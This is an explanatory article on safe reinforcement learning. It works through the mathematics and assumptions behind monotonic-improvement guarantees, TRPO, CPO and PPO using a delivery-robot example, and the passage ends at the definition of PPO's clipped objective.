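# What safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee: monotonic improvement, constrained policy optimisation and model-checked policies

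## What is a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that have brought more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, play strategy games such as Go and, more recently, fine-tune language models.

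Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and in some settings an error can break a machine or injure a person. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both an agent that must not get worse at its job and one that must not hurt anybody.

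A safety guarantee in this literature is a theorem that some measure of the agent's behaviour stays within a bound if certain assumptions hold. Trust-region methods, which keep each change to the agent's behaviour small, guarantee that expected total reward does not fall from one update to the next. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) guarantees that expected cost, a separate total that measures harm, stays near a set limit after each update. Probabilistic model checking proves that the probability of failure is below a stated bound in a given model of the agent and its environment.

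### The basic concepts

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s, a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, discussed below. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, explains that "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot whose battery drains during the day fits this description only if the battery level is part of the state.

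A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and an update is a change to the network's parameters.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

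The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the weight of a reward shrinks with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 3.7 to the return. The weights sum to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Powers of this factor appear in the error terms of the theorems for trust-region methods and CPO, so a discount factor close to 1, which gives weight to distant rewards, also loosens the bounds.

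Because both the environment and the policy can be random, the same policy earns different returns on different days. Its expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average, and ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_0 = s].$$

If the agent instead takes some particular action $a$ first and follows the policy from then on, the expected return is the action-value $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$. The advantage is the difference between the two:

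$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

A positive advantage means that an action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. The state's value is the average of its action-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantages average to zero under that policy. An agent improves by shifting probability towards actions with positive advantage.

### A delivery robot with two routes

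A delivery robot makes one decision on each delivery, which is whether to take a short route or a long one. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has a 5% chance of a fall. The long route earns 6 and has a 0.1% chance of a fall. A fall ends the delivery with no reward.

The short route therefore has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and the long one 0.999 × 6 = 5.994. A policy for this robot is a single number, the probability $p$ of taking the short route. Its expected return is

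$$9.5p + 5.994(1 - p) = 5.994 + 3.506p,$$

and its probability of a fall on any one delivery is

$$0.05p + 0.001(1 - p) = 0.001 + 0.049p .$$

| Probability of the short route | Expected return | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 6.70 | 1.08% |
| 0.5 | 7.75 | 2.55% |
| 1 | 9.50 | 5.00% |

Both quantities rise with $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the value of the starting state is 7.747, so the short route has an advantage of 1.753 and the long route an advantage of −1.753. Learning raises $p$, and nothing in the reward keeps it below 1. At $p = 1$ the robot falls about 50 times in 1,000 deliveries, compared with about once if it always took the long route.

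The designer could respond by subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward for each fall. The best policy switches from always taking the short route to always taking the long one when $0.049c$ exceeds 3.506, that is, when $c$ rises above about 71.6. A designer who wants to keep falls under 1% has to find a large enough penalty by trial and error, and no penalty makes a mixture of routes strictly better than both pure choices. More generally, combining reward and harm into one weighted sum requires tuning the weights, and the result may still break the intended limit (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). These problems motivate methods that state the limit separately.

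### Five questions for any guarantee

Two methods can both come with a proof of safety and still have little in common. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. Which quantity does the guarantee bound?
2. Against what standard?
3. Does it hold during training, or only afterwards?
4. With what confidence?
5. Under which assumptions?

It matters which quantity a guarantee covers. If an update moves the robot from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.5$, its expected return rises by about 1.05 and its chance of a fall more than doubles. This update satisfies a guarantee that return never decreases, but whether it satisfies a guarantee about falls depends on the limit. If each fall counts as a cost of 1 and the robot can fall only once per delivery, the expected cost of a delivery equals the probability of a fall. The two can differ in a longer task, where an agent can incur cost many times. The period a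 guarantee covers also matters. A 5% risk of a fall per delivery amounts to a 99.4% chance of at least one fall in 100 independent deliveries, and even on the long route the chance is 9.5%.

The standard can be relative or absolute. Monotonic improvement, the property behind trust-region methods, compares each policy with the previous one, so a very bad policy that improves slightly satisfies it. A cost limit or a bound on failure probability is a fixed number that a person has to choose, because a proof can't determine whether, for example, a 1% rate of falls is acceptable. García and Fernández describe a case in between, in which expected return may not fall below a set margin. It suits an operator who already has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploring. They also identify a weakness of fixed thresholds, which can be too permissive or too restrictive if chosen badly.

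A guarantee based on trials needs a second probability, called the confidence, to account for the chance that the trials are misleading. Suppose the engineers do not know that the robot has a 5% chance of falling on the short route, and they send it that way 20 times. The chance of seeing no falls is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and they might then conclude that the route is harmless. García and Fernández give the general form for return as $P(\mathbb{E}(R) \geq \alpha) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$, meaning that the expected return is at least $\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A guarantee calculated from a complete model does not need this second probability, because every probability in the model is given.

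This guarantee holds only if the model is right. If ice doubles the risk on the short route, the formula $0.001 + 0.049p$ is still correct for the model but no longer gives the robot's actual risk. Other guarantees rest on other assumptions, such as accurate advantage estimates or a starting policy that is already within the limit.

### How surveys divide the field

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions of "safe", and whether the delivery robot is safe depends on which one is used. One definition requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state, and neither route meets it. Another requires that recognised dangers be kept to an acceptable level, which the long route probably does. A further definition requires that the agent's errors be reversible, meaning that it can always return to the states it has visited. Under this definition,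 a fall matters only if the robot cannot get up again.

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. The first changes what the agent optimises. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk that steers it away from some actions.

García and Fernández distinguish four criteria within the family of methods that change the objective. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst possible return. A risk-sensitive criterion trades expected return against some measure of risk, often the variance of the return. A constrained criterion maximises expected return subject to explicit limits, and the remaining group uses measures from finance such as value-at-risk. Not every criterion suits every problem. The worst outcome on either of the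 robot's routes is a fall that earns nothing, so a pure worst-case criterion ranks the routes equally. Variance separates them, at 4.75 for the short route against 0.04 for the long one, but it does not always separate safe policies from dangerous ones. In a grid world that García and Fernández reproduce from Geibel and Wysotzki, a policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads straight for the goal.

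The constrained criterion has since become the dominant one, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, whose own survey concentrates on it. They sort constraints by what they limit:

- the expected total cost, which is the standard choice;
- the cost at every single step, as with a motor's maximum torque;
- the probability of ever reaching a failure state, such as a fall;
- a measure of the bad tail of outcomes, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases;
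- compliance with a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "always avoid region X unless Y happens".

They also treat reward and harm as competing objectives, so a cost limit selects one of the possible compromises. CPO limits expected total cost, while model checking typically deals with failure probabilities and temporal-logic rules. Monotonic improvement is closest to García and Fernández's constraint that return must stay above a margin. It does not limit harm, so it does not belong on this list.

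*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and separates those that hold on average from those that must hold with probability 1. This distinction applies across most of these categories. The stricter kind usually gives more safety and less reward. No policy for the delivery robot could satisfy a probability-1 ban on falls, since even the long route carries some risk.

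### Safety while learning and safety of the finished policy

A robot that learns to take the long route may fall many times before it does so. If it chooses between the routes at random while it learns, it will fall about 25 times on average in its first 1,000 deliveries, however safe the final policy is. García and Fernández observe that most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, not to make exploration safe.

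Safety in training and safety in use are separate requirements, and a method can also meet the first without the second. Suppose a supervisor walks beside the robot during training and catches it whenever it stumbles, so it never falls. If each rescued delivery still earns its reward, the robot learns that the short route yields a reward of 10 and the long one 6, and it keeps taking the short route after training, when no supervisor is there to catch it.

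Safety is generally harder to guarantee during training than after it. An agent with no prior knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can learn that the state is dangerous, and García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments it cannot avoid all dangerous states without some outside knowledge. Kushwaha and colleagues note that guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe initial policy. One way to avoid danger during training is offline learning, in which the agent trains on recorded data and does not act in the real environment until training is over.

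Wachi and colleagues provide a table of which algorithms are proven safe during training and which only after convergence, when learning has settled. DOPE is the only online method limiting expected total cost that the table lists as proven safe during training, while nearly all of those that enforce a fixed limit at every step with probability 1 are listed as such.

CPO has neither mark. Yet Kushwaha and colleagues credit it with keeping training safe, because its theorem puts a calculable bound on how far cost can exceed the limit after each update. The two surveys most likely agree on the mathematics but use different standards of safety. The theorem covers every update during training, but it allows some overshoot, so a reader who takes "safe" to mean "within the limit" will not count it as a guarantee.

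## What does monotonic improvement guarantee in theory?

Monotonic improvement means that the return $J$ never falls from one policy to the next, so $J(\pi_0) \le J(\pi_1) \le J(\pi_2) \le \dots$. This is easy to achieve in a small problem with policy iteration, a classical algorithm that computes the action-value of every action in every state and then switches to the best action in each state.

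In a large problem the agent has only estimates of those values, and the same switch can make the policy worse. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from a known worst-case result. If the estimated state values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the switch can lower the value of a state by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

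### The performance difference identity

The guarantees in this family start from an identity that compares an old policy $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$. The advantage of an action under the old policy equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\right].$$

Now let the new policy run for an episode, and add up these advantages with a weight of $\gamma^t$ at step $t$. The value of each state after the first enters the sum twice, with a plus sign as the next state and with a minus sign as the present one, so it cancels. The remainder is the episode's return minus the old value of the starting state. Averaging over episodes gives

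$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The delivery robot makes only one decision, so the sum has one term. At $p = 0.5$ its expected return is 7.747 and the short route has an advantage of 1.753. A policy that always takes the short route therefore has an expected return of 7.747 + 1.753 = 9.5.

For longer tasks it helps to group the terms by state. Let $\rho_{\pi}(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ be the discounted number of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s$. Then

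$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The inner sum is the new policy's expected advantage in state $s$. If it is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that estimation and approximation errors will typically make it negative in some states. Whether the return falls then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

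### The surrogate objective and its error

The visit counts $\rho_{\pi'}$ belong to the new policy, and the agent has data only from the old one. Running every candidate policy to count its visits would be very expensive. The surrogate objective therefore uses the old policy's visits:

$$L_{\pi}(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

At $\pi' = \pi$, the surrogate equals the true return and has the same gradient. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises the return, but the gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

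To see what can go wrong, suppose the robot has a second decision to make, at a road crossing on the short route, where it can wait or dash across. Waiting keeps the route's expected return at 9.5, and dashing lowers it to 5.5. The old policy takes the short route on 10% of deliveries and always waits at the crossing, so dashing has an advantage of −4. The new policy takes the short route on 90% of deliveries and always dashes. An update could easily cause both changes by accident, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so a change that makes the robot more likely to take the short route may also make it more likely to dash.

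Without discounting, using the short route more often adds 2.80 to the return. The surrogate includes a loss of 0.40 from dashing, based on only 10% of deliveries, and predicts a net gain of 2.40. But the robot now reaches the crossing on 90% of deliveries, so the actual loss from dashing is 3.60 and the return falls by 0.80.

A smaller update improves performance. If the robot raises its use of the short route from 10% to 20% and dashes on 10% of its crossings, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.31 and the actual gain is 0.27. The error is the product of the two changes and the loss from dashing, so it shrinks much faster than the changes do. It was 0.8 × 1 × 4 = 3.2 in the large update and is 0.1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.04 in the small one.

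### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford turned this observation into an algorithm. Conservative policy iteration first finds a target policy $\bar{\pi}$ that usually takes actions with large advantages, and then moves only part of the way towards it:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s).$$

At each step the agent follows the target with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the target's expected advantage, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of that expected advantage in any state. Kakade and Langford proved that

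$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The term with $\mathbb{A}$ is the gain the surrogate predicts, and the other term bounds the surrogate's error. The proof depends on when the agent first follows the target. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$ it has not done so before step $t$, so its state has the same distribution as under the old policy and the surrogate has no error. Otherwise the state distribution may have changed in any way, and the target's expected advantage may differ from the surrogate's figure by up to $2\varepsilon$. The agent follows the target at step $t$ with probability $\alpha$, so the error at that step is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. Adding up the discounted errors gives the bound.

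For small $\alpha$, the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step guarantees an improvement whenever $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Kakade and Langford choose $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$, scaling all values by $1-\gamma$ so that $\mathbb{A}$ cannot exceed $R$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this puts a weight of at most 0.25% on the target.

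Their guarantee has two qualifications. The algorithm estimates $\mathbb{A}$ from trials, so every update improves the policy only with a chosen high probability. The improvement is also measured from a set of starting states that the designer picks to give the agent experience of states it would otherwise seldom reach. Kakade and Langford say that an update cannot in general improve both this return and the return from the task's real starting states.

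### Safe Policy Iteration

Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues introduced the word "safe" to this line of work in *Safe Policy Iteration* (2013). They call an update safe if it maximises a lower bound on the improvement over the current policy, regardless of whether the new policy could cause harm. Their algorithms stop when no update has a positive bound.

Their contribution was a tighter bound. Kakade and Langford's step size allows for a target that differs completely from the old policy and for advantages as large as the rewards permit. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, an extended version of the earlier work, replace both worst cases with properties of the actual policies. Their step size is

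$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\, D\, S},$$

with a maximum of 1. $D$ is the sum of absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over visited states, and $S$ is the gap between the highest and lowest expected advantage of the target in any state.

The difference can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the target policy differs from a deterministic old policy only in states that make up 5% of visits, where its action has an advantage of 0.5. Then $\mathbb{A} = 0.025$, $D = 0.1$ and $S = 0.5$, which gives a step of about 0.5%. Kakade and Langford's rule gives a step of about 0.00006%, which is roughly 8,000 times smaller.

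A variant of the algorithm gives each state its own mixing weight and leaves the policy unchanged wherever the target has no positive advantage. Metelli and colleagues prove that the single-weight version reaches the optimal policy in a finite number of updates if the values are exact, the agent visits every state and only one policy is optimal. Conservative policy iteration gets ever closer to the optimal policy under these conditions, but its mixing weight never reaches 1.

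### TRPO's Theorem 1

Mixtures are inconvenient when the policy is a neural network. A mixture of two networks is generally not a network of the same kind, so the agent would have to store a growing collection of them. Schulman and colleagues removed this restriction with a theorem that covers any two stochastic policies. In place of the mixing weight it uses the total variation between them. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over a list of options, total variation is

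$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| .$$

With only two options, the total variation between the old and new policies is the change in the probability of either option. If a robot's probability of choosing one option goes from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.6$, the total variation is 0.1.

Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and let $\varepsilon = \max_{s,a}|A^{\pi}(s,a)|$ be the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any state. Theorem 1 then states that

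$$J(\pi') \ge L_{\pi}(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One of the paper's two proofs uses a coupling, which means running both policies on the same random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. If the total variation distance between the policies never exceeds $\alpha$ in any state, the coupled policies can choose the same action in any given state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof then has three steps.

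1. The old policy's advantages average to zero in each state. The new policy's expected advantage therefore comes only from disagreements, and it is at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in absolute value.
2. The probability that the policies have disagreed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. If they have not, they are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. If they have, the expected advantages at step $t$ can differ by up to $4\alpha\varepsilon$.
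3. The discounted errors add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 4\alpha\varepsilon\left(1-(1-\alpha)^t\right) = \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in an episode, and the error comes from later ones. This is why the penalty contains $\alpha^2$. At the road crossing, the surrogate was wrong only because the robot changed its behaviour twice on the same delivery.

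Schulman and colleagues then restate the theorem with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $p$. Changing the robot's policy from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.6$ gives a KL divergence of 0.0204. Changing it from 0.5 to 1 gives a total variation of 0.5 but an infinite KL divergence, because the new policy never takes the long route.

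Since $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the theorem still holds if $\alpha^2$ is replaced by the largest KL divergence in any state. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) uses the sharper inequality $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which halves the penalty. For the robot's move from 0.5 to 0.6, the two sides of this inequality are almost equal, at 0.0100 and 0.0102.

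### Why the return cannot fall

The theorem gives a lower bound on the return of any candidate policy. With $\alpha(\pi,\pi')$ for the largest total variation between the two policies, call this bound

$$M_{\pi}(\pi') = L_{\pi}(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha(\pi, \pi')^2 .$$

If the candidate is the old policy itself, the penalty is zero and the surrogate equals the old return, so $M_{\pi}(\pi) = J(\pi)$. The old policy is always among the candidates, so the policy $\pi'$ that maximises $M_{\pi}$ has a bound at least as high. It follows that

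$$J(\pi') \ge M_{\pi}(\pi') \ge M_{\pi}(\pi) = J(\pi).$$

Repeating the update from each new policy gives a sequence of policies whose expected return never falls. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still present a version of the bound as the theoretical basis for methods that train language models.

### How large a step the theorem certifies

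Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1 in absolute value. In the best case, every state has an action with advantage 1 and another with advantage −1, and the update moves probability $\alpha$ from the worse to the better. The expected advantage is then $2\alpha$ in every state. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the surrogate gain is at most $200\alpha$. The penalty is

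$$\frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\alpha^2 = 39{,}600\,\alpha^2 .$$

The gain exceeds the penalty only if $\alpha$ is below 200/39,600, or about 0.5%. The bound cannot certify improvement for any update that changes the action probabilities in some state by more than this. The largest certified gain is about 0.25, at a step of 0.25%. With steps of that size, an agent needs nearly 400 updates to go from never taking an action to always taking it.

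In general the limit is $\alpha < (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. The largest advantage $\varepsilon$ cancels, so the limit doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled, but it depends strongly on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Sum of the weights | Largest certifiable change in action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.51% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

A similar problem arises without discounting. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a related bound for episodes of fixed length, and its error constant grows roughly with the square of that length. The constant for 1,000-step episodes is about 100 times the constant for 100-step episodes.

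These limits are also optimistic, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the most extreme action in any state, while the gain depends on typical actions. If the average gain is a tenth of the best case, the limit at $\gamma = 0.99$ drops to about 0.05%.

A larger step may still raise the return, and often will, because the bound has to hold even in the worst environment consistent with $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Schulman and colleagues accept that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm replaces it with a fixed limit on KL divergence. Sun and colleagues object that a fixed limit does not depend on the size of the advantages. The penalty in the theorem grows with $\varepsilon$, so an update within the limit can still lower the return if some advantages are large.

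### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the exact advantage of every action in every state. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, argue that no realistic system with approximate value functions can meet this requirement. They propose an algorithm whose value estimates never decrease and never exceed the true values, if the initial estimates are suitably pessimistic. This guarantee is weaker than monotonic improvement, because a policy may get worse as long as its true value doesn't fall below the estimate.

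Estimated advantages are still usable if their largest error is known. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proves a bound in which that error adds to the penalty. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, estimates that may be off by 0.5 halve the largest certifiable change, to about 0.25%. In practice the largest error is seldom known. The method in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model of its environment, and it cannot guarantee monotonic improvement because, as an appendix explains, it has no proven upper limit on this error.

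The algorithm in Schulman and colleagues' paper also assumes exact maximisation of $M_{\pi}$, although the proof works for any policy $\pi'$ with $M_{\pi}(\pi') \ge M_{\pi}(\pi)$. This condition is hard to check because the penalty depends on the largest change in the policy at any state, and Achiam notes that nobody can evaluate this maximum when the full set of states is unknown. He replaces the maximum with an average over visited states, and Constrained Policy Optimization later applied the same change to costs.

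Finally, the environment must stay the same between updates. If ice doubles the risk of a fall on the short route, the expected return of a robot that always takes that route drops from 9.5 to 9.0, no matter how careful its last update was.

### Is monotonic improvement a form of safety?

Suppose all these conditions hold. The delivery robot begins on the long route and raises $p$ from 0 to 1 in five updates of 0.2. Each update adds about 0.70 to the expected return and about one percentage point to the probability of a fall. The sequence satisfies monotonic improvement but ends with a 5% risk of a fall. In the original version with one decision per delivery, the state distribution cannot shift, so the surrogate is exact and the robot could make the whole change in a single certified update.

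The guarantee can also prevent a safety correction. Suppose the operator wants the robot to go back from $p = 1$ to $p = 0.2$, which would cut the probability of a fall from 5% to 1.08%. The change would also lower the expected return from 9.5 to 6.70, so a method that enforces monotonic improvement must reject it.

A defender of the method can reply that the reward was wrong and should have included a penalty for each fall. Monotonic improvement would then apply to a return that includes the harm. For this robot, the reply is correct with a penalty such as 100, well above the threshold of about 71.6, because every update that raises the return then also makes falls less likely.

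The penalty only works if the robot detects its falls. If its sensor registers only half of them, a penalty of 100 acts like a penalty of 50, and learning pushes $p$ back up to 1. The penalty must also grow with the reward. If the reward for a delivery by the short route rises from 10 to 16, that route yields 15.2 − 5 = 10.2 even with the full penalty of 100, compared with 5.894 for the long route, so the robot goes back to the short route. The theorem covers only the sum of reward and penalty, so the return can keep rising while falls become more frequent.

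Heavy penalties also slow certified learning in longer tasks. If an action in some state makes a fall certain, a penalty of 100 gives that action an advantage of about −100, which raises $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 100. If the gains from other actions stay the same, the largest change the theorem can certify at $\gamma = 0.99$ shrinks from about 0.5% to about 0.005%.

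## Does the guarantee hold for TRPO and PPO as they are run?

Schulman and colleagues turned their theorem into a practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). It replaces the theorem's penalty with a fixed limit on the policy change, averages that change over states, estimates advantages from samples and optimises only approximately. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole, on simulated robots that learn to swim, hop and walk, and on seven Atari games. They report that it "tends to give monotonic improvement", a weaker claim than the theorem's.

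### How TRPO departs from its theorem

At each update, TRPO looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi'} L_{\pi}(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s))\right] \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a limit that the designer picks. Schulman and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ in all their experiments.

The theorem's penalty makes steps very small, and Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. An algorithm similar to TRPO but with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the pole and swimmer tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward.

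TRPO loses the guarantee of improvement by replacing the theorem's penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. Under the theorem, an update's predicted gain is always at least as large as the largest possible error in the surrogate, but TRPO never checks this. Even if the KL divergence stayed below 0.01 in every state, action probabilities could change by about 7%, which is 14 times the largest change for which the theorem can guarantee improvement at $\gamma = 0.99$. With advantages of at most 1, the surrogate could predict a gain of at most 14 for such a step, while the theorem's error term would be 198.

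TRPO also limits the average KL divergence across states, whereas the theorem uses the largest in any state. Limiting it in every state would require one constraint per state, which is impractical in a large problem. The average allows big changes in states that the old policy seldom visits. With a limit of 0.01, if a state makes up 1% of visits and the policy doesn't change in any other state, the KL divergence in that state can reach 1. That is enough for the probability of an action to go from 50% to about 96%. This matters if the new policy then visits the state more often, as the delivery robot did at the road crossing.

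Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter limit only on the pole-balancing task, where the policy had six parameters. The policy learned somewhat more slowly than under the limit on average KL divergence, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence that the same holds for their walking robot, whose policy had 8,206 parameters.

The theorem also requires exact advantages, and TRPO has only samples. In its basic version it runs the old policy and adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. It then weights each sample by the probability ratio

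$$w = \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

so that data from the old policy can score a new one. If a candidate policy would take the short route on 60% of deliveries and the old one took it on 50%, every recorded short trip counts 1.2 times. A second version, called vine, returns the simulator to a state it has already visited and tries several actions from there. This gives more accurate advantages but needs a system that can restart from any state, which a physical robot usually can't do.

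When advantages are estimated from samples, an update can raise the estimated surrogate but lower the true one, so any guarantee holds at best with high probability. Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of this error would apply here too, but they omit it for simplicity. They reduced the error by using large batches, with a million simulated steps per update for the hopping and walking robots.

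Finally, TRPO solves its optimisation problem approximately:

1. It replaces the surrogate with a linear function, whose slope is the gradient $g$, and the KL divergence with a quadratic function, whose curvature is a matrix $H$.
2. It finds a direction $x$ by approximately solving $Hx = g$ with the conjugate gradient algorithm. This method only multiplies $H$ by vectors and never stores the matrix, which for the walking robot would have about 67 million entries.
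3. It takes the longest step in that direction that the quadratic function allows, which has length $\sqrt{2\delta / x^{\top} H x}$.
4. It checks the actual surrogate and the actual average KL divergence on the sample, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. This is the line search.

Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". With the line search, the approximation matters little in theory. TRPO may miss the best policy within the limit, but a guarantee requires only a policy whose surrogate is no worse than the old policy's.

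### The guarantee that survives

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved how much of the guarantee remains when an algorithm limits the average KL divergence. Their Proposition 1 follows from three facts.

1. The old policy is within the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy that maximises the surrogate has a gain of zero or more.
2. The surrogate's error is at most $\frac{2\gamma\bar{\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the average total variation between the two policies. Here $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected advantage over the old one.
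3. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

Together these give

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar{\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is negative for every positive $\delta$, so the proposition limits how far the return can fall in one update but does not rule out a fall. With TRPO's usual settings, the permitted fall is about $1{,}400\,\bar{\varepsilon}$. Falls can also add up, so if the bound allows a loss of 0.1 per update, 50 updates could lower the return by 5 without violating it. The robot's large update at the road crossing lowered the return even though it raised the surrogate.

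The proof covers the fixed limit, the averaging over states and, because of the line search, the approximate optimisation. It does not cover sampling, because it assumes exact values for the surrogate and the average divergence.

The original experiments don't show how often the return fell in practice. Schulman and colleagues plotted the average of five runs for each robot task, and an average can rise steadily while individual runs go up and down. They ran each version of TRPO only once on each Atari game.

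### PPO and its clipped objective

TRPO's conjugate gradient step is expensive to compute. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2017, avoids it by building the limit into the objective. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\, A\right)\right],$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage of the sampled action and $\kappa$ is usually 0.2. The clip function leaves the ratio $w$ alone between 0.8 and 1.2 and replaces any value outside this range with the nearer end.

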